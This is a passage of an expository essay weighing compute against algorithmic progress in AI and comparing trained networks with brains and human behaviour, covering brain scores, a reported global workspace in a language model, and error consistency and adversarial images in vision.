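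In image recognition, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that developers could match AlexNet with 1/44 of the training compute it needed in 2012.

This measure puts methods and compute in the same unit. If developers use 100 times the compute and methods that are 10 times as efficient, the result is as good as using 1,000 times the compute with the old methods. Because the two factors multiply, researchers usually divide the credit in proportion to the logarithms of the factors. Here, 100 is 10² and 10 is 10¹, so compute gets two-thirds of the credit and methods get one-third.

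The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. From the records of hundreds of models, they estimated that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Training compute grew by about seven powers of ten over the same period. The logarithm of 22,000 is 4.3, so compute's share is

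7 / (7 + 4.3) ≈ 62 per cent

This calculation divides the credit consistently, but any error in the 22,000 figure would carry through to the result. That figure is estimated from past models that companies built for their own reasons, and later models tended to have both more compute and better methods. Developers may also base their spending on a training run on how good they think their method is. Parker Whitfill argued in a 2025 note that correcting for this kind of bias could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. Compute's share would then be about 68 per cent.

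### Testing the methods one at a time

In experiments, researchers can avoid this problem by training two networks on the same data and changing only the method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to find out which improvements made up the 22,000. They started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

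Most of the components made little difference. The largest gain, 1.87, came from applying normalisation before each block of calculations instead of after it. Normalisation keeps the network's activity within a steady range. AdamW, which adapts the size of each weight's correction, had a gain of 1.67 over ordinary gradient descent. Different schedules for shrinking the corrections during training changed efficiency by less than 5 per cent.

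The gains also did not multiply as expected. Gundlach and his colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four older components at once. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 3.55-fold advantage in efficiency for the modern transformer, but the measured advantage was only 1.33-fold. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the recurrent design that transformers largely replaced. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Here the predicted advantage was 21.7-fold, and the measured advantage was 7.9-fold.

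Their explanation is that the parts of a design suit each other. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because nothing around it fits. Someone who tested each old part in a new car would therefore overestimate how much each new part had contributed. The exact figures also depend on the method. Using individual training runs instead of curves fitted to many runs changes 1.33 to 2.7 and 7.9 to 5.9.

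Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research. Better tokenisers, which split text into tokens, might contribute a factor of about 1.6, and better selection of training text a factor of up to 3. A mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token, might contribute a factor of 2. Even with all of these, the total came to about 76, nearly 300 times too small.

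### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes to see whether the missing efficiency appears at larger scale. Using the same kind of power law as the scaling laws, they found that ten times the compute removed about 19 per cent of a transformer's avoidable loss but only 14 per cent of an LSTM's. The gap therefore widened with scale, and an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 but 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Modern and retro transformers, by contrast, improved at nearly the same rate.

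Switching from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's, which gave more of the compute to training text, also helps more as the compute budget grows.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical leading model in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's | 3.7 | 16% |
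| All the other improvements they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes whose value depends on scale therefore make up 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain. The estimate of 22,000 is still 6.5 times the reconstructed total. The difference could come from better data, many small improvements that nobody tested, or errors in either estimate.

The main weakness is how far the curves are extrapolated. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the usual formula. The 2023 compute figure is about 65,000 times larger. Changing the difference between the two curves' slopes by up to 25 per cent in either direction would put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still matched the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The result also assumes that the LSTMs performed as well as they could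 have. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that more tuning might narrow the gap.

The figure of 3.7 for training on more text comes from Hoffmann's formula with its original constants, which Besiroglu's group later corrected. It also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice until 2022, but for many models nobody knows whether they did.

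The experiments show fairly directly that transformers gain more from extra compute than LSTMs do, at least among small models. It is much less certain that this explains most of a decade's progress. If it does, the division into 62 per cent and 38 per cent obscures how much the gains from new methods depend on compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the new methods together might be worth only a factor of 20. The other factor of about 170 appears only when a developer also has far more compute.

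If compute's gain is taken as seven powers of ten, as before, about 66 per cent of the combined logarithmic gain comes from compute alone and 12 per cent from methods that help even at small scale. The remaining 21 per cent or so needed both. That share can be credited to algorithms if compute came first, or to compute if the transformer came first, and the arithmetic doesn't show which order is right.

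The choice of baseline can also create the appearance of progress when nobody has invented anything. If researchers train larger versions of the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year, its efficiency seems to grow by about 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM, because the gap between the two widens with size. But it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout.

### Why the estimates differ

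Estimates that include training after pretraining are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. This let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. Companies sometimes release a family of models that differ in size but share a training recipe. In three families of Meta's Llama models, the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is worth a factor of

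e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

in training compute.

That figure depends heavily on k, which comes from only four models in each family. If compute helps less, better methods must explain more of the observed progress. The Llama 2 models gave a gain of about 4 a year and the Llama 3.1 models about 20, and Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50. They excluded models trained on the outputs of larger ones, because the training compute of such a model doesn't include the compute used for the larger model. They also assumed that the value of a better method does not depend on scale, although they noted that it might.

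*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists two more estimates that cover all stages of training. Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated a factor of 3.5 a year in 2025, and Anson Ho estimated a factor of 10 a year in 2026. The table adds compute's share of the logarithmic gain, assuming training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use.

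| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 66% |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 58% |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | All training | 3.5 | 53% |
| Ho and colleagues | All training, from benchmark scores | 6 (range 1–50) | 44% (range 27–100%) |
| Ho, 2026 | All training | 10 | 38% |

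Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggested a still higher figure in a December 2025 post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. At that rate, compute's share would be about a quarter. "Catch-up" refers to how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Matching a level is easier than reaching it first, because later developers can copy methods that work and train on text generated by earlier models.

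Some of these differences therefore come from what each measure counts. A measure based on pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning and the ability to reason at length. Gundlach and colleagues exclude both from their total, but they cite an estimate that reasoning alone is worth as much as a roughly tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although it makes the models more expensive to use.

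Data is another source of disagreement. When a company filters its training text better or pays experts to write examples, the model improves without extra training compute, so most estimates count the gain as algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's view that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on this. If Millidge is right, much of the gain that these estimates attribute to better algorithms comes from better data, and some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote and sorted the text.

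### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the best-known example of a model that is better than its predecessor but probably took less compute to train. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, scores 2.65. Leading models improved by about 0.55 a year on this scale, so the gap equals about a year's progress, but OpenAI released the two models less than six months apart.

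With k at 0.168, a difference of 0.56 is equivalent to increasing training compute about 28-fold. With the values of k from the separate Llama families, the equivalent increase ranges from 16-fold to about 100-fold. If GPT-5's training took less compute than GPT-4.5's, the gain from better methods would be even larger.

This comparison shows that a better model doesn't always need a larger training run. It is weaker evidence of how much compute contributed. The two models differ in their data, their reinforcement learning and how much they reason, and their scores alone can't establish which difference mattered most. GPT-5's score also benefits from long reasoning, and the compute used for that reasoning isn't counted as training compute.

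Training compute also leaves out the compute used to find better methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that, in 2024, final training runs took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute, and the rest went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A company with much less compute might have had enough for a final run the size of GPT-5's without discovering how to make it work. So some of the gain from GPT-5's methods may also have depended on compute.

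### Whether methods had to depend on scale

If better methods need more compute to be useful, progress should slow when compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, from 10 to 1,000, leaves capability at 100, because there is too little compute to take advantage of the better algorithms.

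But they also suggest another reason past methods have worked best at large scale. Developers expected to have more compute each year, so they looked for methods that work well with more compute. They had little reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed budget, or that help only at a scale they could never reach. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for different methods, as some university groups with small budgets already do.

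On this reading, the growth of compute helped determine which algorithms people found. The record since 2012, a period of quickly rising budgets, would therefore be a poor guide to what would have happened without that growth. Cunningham and colleagues offer this as a possibility and do not test it. They say that Gundlach's group showed "conclusively" that algorithmic progress has favoured large scale, but that word seems too strong for a result that depends on such a long extrapolation. Cunningham and colleagues' point about incentives would still hold if algorithmic progress favoured large scale less than Gundlach's group thinks.

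### Where the better methods came from

None of these estimates separates methods inspired by the brain from others, so finding out how much biology contributed requires looking at the history of each improvement.

| Improvement | Estimated gain | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM | 352 at 2023 scale | Machine translation, and the wish to process many tokens at once |
| Reasoning models | about 10 | Reinforcement learning and step-by-step answers |
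| More text for each parameter | 3.7 at 2023 scale | Curves fitted to training runs |
| Better selection of text | up to 3 | Filtering web pages and comparing the results |
| Mixture of experts | up to 2 | Research on networks with specialised parts |
| Better placement of normalisation | 1.87 | Attempts to make deep networks train reliably |
| Better tokenisers | up to about 1.7 | Data compression |
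| AdamW | 1.67 | Mathematical optimisation |
| Rotary position signal | 1.44 | Geometry |
| SwiGLU, a different function f | 1.17 | Trying out variants |

The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, which are less brain-like because they do not carry the past in a changing internal state. Researchers found the mathematical link between transformers and the hippocampus only later. Training on more text per parameter also made language models' learning less like children's.

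Some of the smaller improvements have a better claim to a biological or psychological origin. The mixture of experts goes back to work around 1991 by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and others, who were interested in how the brain might divide a task such as identifying and locating an object. Modern developers use the design mainly to save computation. Normalisation resembles a process in the visual cortex in which neurons damp their neighbours' responses, and AlexNet's designers mentioned real neurons when they explained a similar step. However, the gain of 1.87 comes from where engineers put the step, a detail they did not take from the cortex.

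Some improvements need little theory of any kind. When Noam Shazeer introduced SwiGLU in 2020, for example, he offered no explanation for why it worked and jokingly credited "divine benevolence".

Reasoning models are the strongest case for giving the study of learning some of the credit. Research on animals helped to shape reinforcement learning, and the models write out intermediate steps, as people do when a problem is too long to hold in their heads. They could learn to do this because their training text contains many examples of it. But students don't usually learn mathematics by making hundreds or thousands of attempts at the same problem and being rewarded for the ones a program marks as correct, which is how these models are trained. Psychology deserves some of the credit for the factor of ten, but nobody has measured how much.

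Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction suggests a rough upper limit on neuroscience's contribution to pretraining. Everything apart from the transformer and the extra text accounts for a combined factor of 2.6. Even if all of that had come from neuroscience, it would be 12 per cent of the logarithmic gain from better methods, and about 4 per cent of the gain from methods and compute together.

This limit applies only to improvements on an LSTM. LSTMs and transformers both use artificial neurons, which McCulloch and Pitts introduced, and weights learned by backpropagation, so these figures leave out what those ideas contributed. Similarly, the image-recognition figure leaves out the contribution of convolution, because AlexNet already used it.

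The figures also don't measure how much human-like learning could add, since developers have not trained leading models that way. Compute-equivalent gain might be the wrong measure of it. A brain does far more computation per word than a language model, so a method that learned as a child does might need more compute than a transformer to reach the same loss. Its compute-equivalent gain would then be below 1, even if it needed only a thousandth of the text.

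## Whether trained networks come to resemble brains inside

A network whose design and training owe little to biology can still come to represent pictures or sentences much as a brain does. Neuroscientists test for this by measuring how well a network's internal activity predicts brain activity recorded for the same pictures or sentences. They call the result brain predictivity, or a brain score.

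### How a brain score works

A network's units don't correspond to particular neurons, so researchers combine them in a formula:

predicted response = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ + b

Here u₁ to uₙ are the activities of the network's units. The researchers choose the numbers c and b that best fit a neuron's recorded responses to some of the pictures, then use the formula to predict the neuron's responses to the rest.

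Suppose there is only one unit, its activity for three pictures is 1, 2 and 3, and the neuron fires 11, 18 and 31 times a second. The best-fitting line is then 10 times the unit's activity. For four new pictures the unit's activity is 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the line predicts 10, 20, 30 and 40 spikes a second. If the neuron actually fires 20, 10, 40 and 30 times a second, the correlation between prediction and recording is 0.6, where 1 would be perfect.

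A neuron's response to the same picture varies from one viewing to the next, so no model could score 1. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the best score the recordings allow, and divide the model's score by it. With a ceiling of 0.8, the score in the example becomes 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Some groups square this and say that the network explains 56 per cent of the explainable variation.

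Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, used recordings from 168 electrodes in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognising objects. They fitted the formula to 90 per cent of 2,560 images, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times.

The formula can only add up what the network's units already provide, so a high score means that the information driving the neuron is easy to read from the network. The network may still have calculated that information in a completely different way from the brain. The score also doesn't fall if the network represents a great deal that the brain does not.

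### The first matches

The founding result for vision came from Daniel Yamins and colleagues, who showed in 2014 that units in networks trained to recognise objects in pictures could predict the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, recall that a network trained only to classify objects even matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict their responses. This suggested that the need to recognise objects had shaped that part of the brain. Networks trained without labels have since matched the neurons well too, which makes the conclusion less clear.

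Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported a similar result for language in 2021. They compared 43 models with three sets of recordings from people reading or listening. Two came from functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue, and one from electrodes on the brain's surface. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL predicted the recordings best, and on one set it accounted for all the explainable variation. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain, too, understands language by predicting what comes next.

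### The convergence hypothesis

If networks trained on such different tasks all resemble the brain, perhaps all capable systems develop similar representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI models are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's view that the things people see are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

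Huh and colleagues' evidence comes mainly from comparing models with one another. A vision model receives photographs and a language model receives their captions. For each item, a program can list the ten others that each model represents most similarly. If the two models' lists for a photograph of a beagle and its caption share four items, the overlap is 40 per cent. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap between vision and language models increases as the models get larger.

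The trend depends on the measure, however. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only with this kind of nearest-neighbour overlap. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains the worry that larger models offer more possible correlations, some of which will be due to chance. For example, if researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the best match, they choose from 144 comparisons for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models.

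The same paper raises the philosophical objection that two systems can vary together without representing the same thing. For example, one might respond to dogs and the other to fur, and a set of photographs in which nearly all the furry things are dogs would not reveal the difference.

Huh and colleagues mention brains only briefly. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) infers from their hypothesis that if brains and good models are both approaching the same picture of reality, whatever makes models better should also make them more like brains.

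### What happens as models get larger

In vision, that holds only up to a point. Gokce and Schrimpf trained over 600 models of different sizes and designs on different numbers of images, and summarised the results with two curves:

neural fit = 0.48 − 0.55 × (C / 10¹³)^−0.16

behavioural fit = 1 − 1.4 × (C / 10¹³)^−0.06

C is the training compute in FLOP. Behavioural fit measures whether a model confuses the same objects as primates do. The table lists the values given by the curves.

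| Training compute (FLOP) | Neural fit | Behavioural fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²¹ | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| No limit | 0.48 | 1.00 |

The neural fit levels off at less than half of the maximum the recordings allow, while the behavioural fit keeps rising. Gokce and Schrimpf expect the behavioural fit to approach a perfect score at large scale, but that is a long extrapolation. By their formula, a score of 0.9 would take about 10³² FLOP, a million times the compute of today's largest training runs.

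In their experiments, convolutional networks matched the recordings fairly well even before training, and a network with recurrent loops did well after seeing few images. The advantage of these brain-inspired features shrank as the training data grew, and the different designs ended up with similar scores.

Linsley and colleagues found that models' fit to the brain gets worse once they pass a certain level of accuracy. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their similarity to brains, the best scores rose with accuracy on ImageNet until models got about 70 per cent of the pictures right and explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses. Among more accurate models, the scores fell. The researchers found the same reversal when they tested several hundred publicly available models on other recordings from monkeys. EVA-02, a 2023 model that outperforms people on a version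 of ImageNet, fitted the neurons' responses no better than a small model from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues suspect that the most accurate networks rely on features that primates do not use. They asked people to mark the parts of each picture that mattered for recognising the object, and compared these with the parts that influenced each network. The most accurate networks matched people's choices less closely than somewhat weaker ones did, and often relied on backgrounds or even watermarks.

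Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau and Linsley's group found a decline, perhaps because they compared different models. Gokce and Schrimpf trained theirs under controlled conditions, whereas the public models that Linsley's group studied differ in training data, methods and much else. The decline may come from the way developers now train vision models rather than from high accuracy itself. A further experiment by Linsley's group supports this explanation. When they trained networks to rely on the parts of pictures that people had marked, the networks fit the neurons better.

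*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) followed eight language models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, through training on 300 billion tokens. It compared them with recordings from the brain's language network, a set of regions that respond strongly to language. Brain scores hardly changed over the first 128 million tokens, rose steeply to a peak at around 8 billion, and then levelled off or declined.

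The rise in brain scores followed the models' progress in grammar much more closely than their progress in reasoning and world knowledge, which continued long after the scores levelled off. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the models "outgrow" the language network. People with damage confined to that network can lose their language but still do mathematics, so other parts of the brain must handle much of what the models learn later. The models could therefore still be growing more like those parts after their likeness to the language network stops increasing.

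The steep rise began once the models had trained on about as much language as a child hears by the age of 12. This is weak evidence that a brain-like model needs that much text, because the developers corrected the weights only once every 2 million tokens. After 128 million tokens, each model had made only about 64 corrections.

Researchers disagree about whether larger language models match brain recordings better. Hong and colleagues reported in 2024 that models with billions of parameters matched them better than models with millions. But larger models also have more units, which gives the formula that fits the models to the recordings more inputs. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used 128 units from every model, size no longer reliably predicted how well a model matched the recordings.

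### What a model can predict without understanding language

A larger problem is that a network can predict brain activity while relying on different features from the brain. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues raised this objection to vision research in 2022. For example, a network might recognise cows by the grass around them, while a neuron responds to their shape. Since cows in photographs usually stand on grass, the network would still predict the neuron's activity well. They argued that researchers should run experiments that change one feature at a time, such as showing a cow on a beach.

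In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) found a more basic problem in the language results. In one of the three sets of recordings that Schrimpf's group used, ten people read short passages one sentence at a time. The group chose the test sentences at random, so the training and test data often contained sentences from the same passage. Because brain activity changes slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, neighbouring sentences produce similar recordings whatever their content.

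Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline with no information about language to show how much this mattered. It assigned similar numbers to sentences from the same passage and unrelated numbers to sentences from different passages. With the random division, it matched or outperformed GPT-2 XL on all three sets of recordings. It also accounted for over 80 per cent of the variation that GPT-2 XL explained in the recordings of people reading passages, over half in another set and nearly all in the third.

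The researchers then kept each passage entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. The baseline's score necessarily fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed significantly higher. Models like GPT-2, which read only from left to right, no longer had a consistent advantage over models that read in both directions. As in the 2021 findings, models that take context into account predicted brain activity better than those that give each word the same numbers in every sentence.

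A transformer with random weights also predicts brain activity to some extent, which is another reason for caution. Schrimpf's group had suggested that the transformer's structure might be somewhat brain-like. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, found a simpler explanation for GPT-2 XL. Some units in the untrained network have a positive average output, so their activity summed over a sentence grows with the sentence's length. The network's position signals also make its activity similar for sentences at the same place in different passages. Sentence length and position fully accounted for the untrained network's score.

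An untrained network can also score well because it gives the same word the same numbers each time. Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022) attributed much of the untrained score to this in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, and found that training raised the score.

AlKhamissi's group, which includes Schrimpf, adopted the stricter test and held out whole topics. This halved the trained models' scores on the passages, but untrained models still scored about half as high as trained ones. The group's explanation is that even a random transformer combines information from several words, and that attention together with position signals produces the highest scores. But Feghhi's group considers those position signals a confound, and holding out a topic does not remove them, because the new passage also has a first and last sentence.

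Even a fair test may not identify the right model. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) took 20 vision models, used one of them to generate artificial judgements about pictures, and then fitted all 20 to those judgements. The model that generated the judgements should have fitted best, but it did so less than 80 per cent of the time, even with millions of judgements. The test used judgements rather than brain recordings, but a linear fit to recordings can also adjust a wrong model to match the data.

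### The case for brain scores

Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who works on such comparisons, agreed that the random division was a mistake, but in *Open reviews* (2025) he warned against rejecting the whole field because of it. He checked more than a dozen other papers and found that most had separated their test data properly. Hadidi and colleagues also write that many studies avoid these problems.

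Nastase also pointed out that Schrimpf's three sets of recordings came from only ten, five and five people. The link between predicting words and predicting brain activity disappeared in these recordings under stricter testing, but Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King had found it in fMRI recordings from 100 people. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth also found it in people who each listened to five hours of stories. Antonello and Huth doubted that it means the brain works by predicting words, because a model trained to predict text may simply learn features useful for many purposes, including whatever the brain does.

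Other experiments make it harder to explain the scores by the networks' structure alone. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compared language models with similar transformers trained on proteins, and the correlations with brain activity were specific to the models trained on human language. This is a fairly easy test to pass, since the protein models were not trained on any sentences. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, researchers trained models to predict brain activity badly while keeping their ability to predict text, and these models did worse on a large collection of language tasks. That suggests the features that models share with the brain are useful for language, although the training may have damaged other features.

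Brain scores can also show what models lack. In *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, the brain responses that models failed to predict mostly involved social and emotional understanding or physical common sense. Training GPT-2 XL further on these subjects improved its predictions, at least for the stories in the experiment.

The defenders' claim is often modest. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) says the results indicate "at least some correspondence" with the brain's language network, but that the match is not one-to-one. The evidence supports this claim, but not the stronger one that a high score makes a network a working model of the brain.

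A stricter test for vision supports this distinction. Each visual area of the brain resembles some areas more than others, and the pattern is much the same from person to person. A model that truly matched one area should therefore resemble the other areas in the same pattern. In *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), even models with top brain scores often failed this test, and models with nearly equal scores gave very different patterns. The paper suggests that ordinary scores may be good enough for choosing a tool to predict brain activity, but not for deciding whether a model works as the visual cortex does. For language, *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports that the models tested failed a stricter set of checks, though it is a single-author preprint.

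### A workspace inside a language model

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported a different kind of likeness, in how a language model organises its information. They had looked for it because of global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processes, such as those for recognising faces or keeping balance, which mostly run separately and without awareness. A person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace, which holds very little at once and which all these processes can read. The person can then talk about it, keep it in mind and use it for whatever they are doing.

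Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began by looking for activity that a model was ready to put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in its activity would affect the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones:

J = average of ∂(final activity) / ∂(activity in this layer)

The researchers averaged over a thousand prompts so that J would reflect what the activity tends to make the model say across many texts, not just in one. They multiply a layer's activity by J and convert the result into token scores, as the model does at its last layer, to get a ranked list of words. They call this method the Jacobian lens and the activity it picks out the J-space.

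The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model uses it for much more than speaking. When the researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7, although the model wrote neither. In another experiment, they gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" in the J-space with "French". The model then said that the passage was in French and that the country's old currency was the franc. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

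This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the activity and saw specific effects. Suppressing the J-space likewise left the model fluent but made complex reasoning much harder. The division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing resembles the one in the theory, and nobody designed it into the model. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

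Gurnee and colleagues did not compare the model's internal activity with brain recordings, so their finding doesn't show that the two match. The model and the brain were also not fully independent cases. The researchers used the theory to decide what to look for, which is the problem Gershman raised about hypotheses that pass between the two fields. The model had also learned from text by people, who mostly write about things they are conscious of.

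Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory's account of the brain, discuss how language models differ from brains in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In the brain, activity circulates in loops that keep information in the workspace, while a transformer passes activity forward through its layers once for each token. The brain may also have specialised neurons for the workspace, whereas the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. The J-space can hold about 25 concepts, compared with three or four items in human working memory, but many of these concepts overlap, and further analysis suggested about six separate ideas.

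Information also enters the human workspace abruptly, in a burst of activity that spreads through the brain. Claude's J-space settled on one interpretation of ambiguous evidence in a similarly all-or-none way. But Dehaene and Naccache want more tests, such as showing a model images that gradually become clearer.

None of this establishes that the model has experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that, and use "conscious access" only for information that a system can report and reason with. In the same collection of comments, researchers at Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious, call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness so far from research on the inner workings of language models. They remain very uncertain whether such models experience anything, and doubt parts of the case for a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache think consciousness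 is nothing more than this kind of processing, but they urge caution in comparing Claude's mind with a person's. Claude has no body, and a conversation doesn't change its weights, so they think it probably lacks any sense of being the same self over time.

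## Whether trained networks behave like people

Behaviour is easier to compare than internal activity, because researchers only have to give people and networks the same task and record their answers. People and networks with equal scores can still behave very differently, just as two students who both get 80 per cent in an exam may have misunderstood entirely different parts of the course.

### Equal scores and equal mistakes

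Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. It starts from how often two observers agree, in the sense that both get an item right or both get it wrong, and corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a network each recognise 80 of 100 pictures. If their mistakes are unrelated, they should both be right on about 64 pictures (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on about 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so chance agreement is 68 per cent. The table gives three possible results for a network with this score.

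| Network's mistakes | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | Agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same as the person's | 76 | 16 | 8 | 92% | 0.75 |
| Unrelated to the person's | 64 | 4 | 32 | 68% | 0 |
| Never the same as the person's | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | −0.25 |

A high value doesn't prove that two systems work the same way, since different methods can give the same answers. But if two systems make unrelated mistakes, they are probably not using the same method.

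Geirhos and his co-authors compared people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. On line drawings, and on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the networks and people made errors on the same images little more often than chance would predict. The networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. The researchers also tested CORnet-S, a network with recurrent loops that others had called the best current model of the primate visual system. Although CORnet-S predicts brain activity well, its mistakes were much like those of an ordinary ResNet-50 and no closer to those of people.

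### Texture and adversarial images

Researchers found one reason for the difference by using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that people go by the shape about 95 per cent of the time, while a standard ResNet-50 goes by the texture 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

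The size of this gap depends partly on the pictures. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) measured how well people agreed on which object a texture came from. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.29 for the textures in the original test and 0.80 for a new set. *Visual Anagrams* reports that removing texture from the background makes the same network appear to rely more on shape than on texture.

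Networks still have trouble with shape in other tests. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that leading models did much better with the shapes of familiar objects than with abstract shapes, while people were nearly perfect at both.

The preference for texture is not built into the design of these networks. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes a ResNet-50 trained on pictures that gradually gained sharpness, contrast and colour, as a baby's sight does. One version relied on shape 70 per cent of the time and was slightly more accurate than the same network with ordinary training. Another reached 83 per cent, close to the human range, but lost about four points of accuracy.

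Adversarial images are a more dramatic failure. Instead of using the slope of the loss for each weight to improve the network, an attacker calculates the slope for each dot in the picture and uses it to make the answer worse. Suppose a unit adds up 10,000 dots, with weights of either 0.01 or −0.01. If the attacker changes every dot's brightness by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by

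10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

A change to a picture that nobody would notice may be enough to change a network's answer. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues used such a change to make a network identify a panda as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence.

Newer networks are still vulnerable to adversarial changes. In 2025 Zhaoyi Li and colleagues reported success rates above 90 per cent for attacks on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. People with enough time to look still recognise an altered picture of a panda, but they aren't completely immune. In a 2018 experiment by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues at Google, adversarial changes influenced people's answers when they saw a picture for less than a tenth of a second.

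### What larger training sets changed

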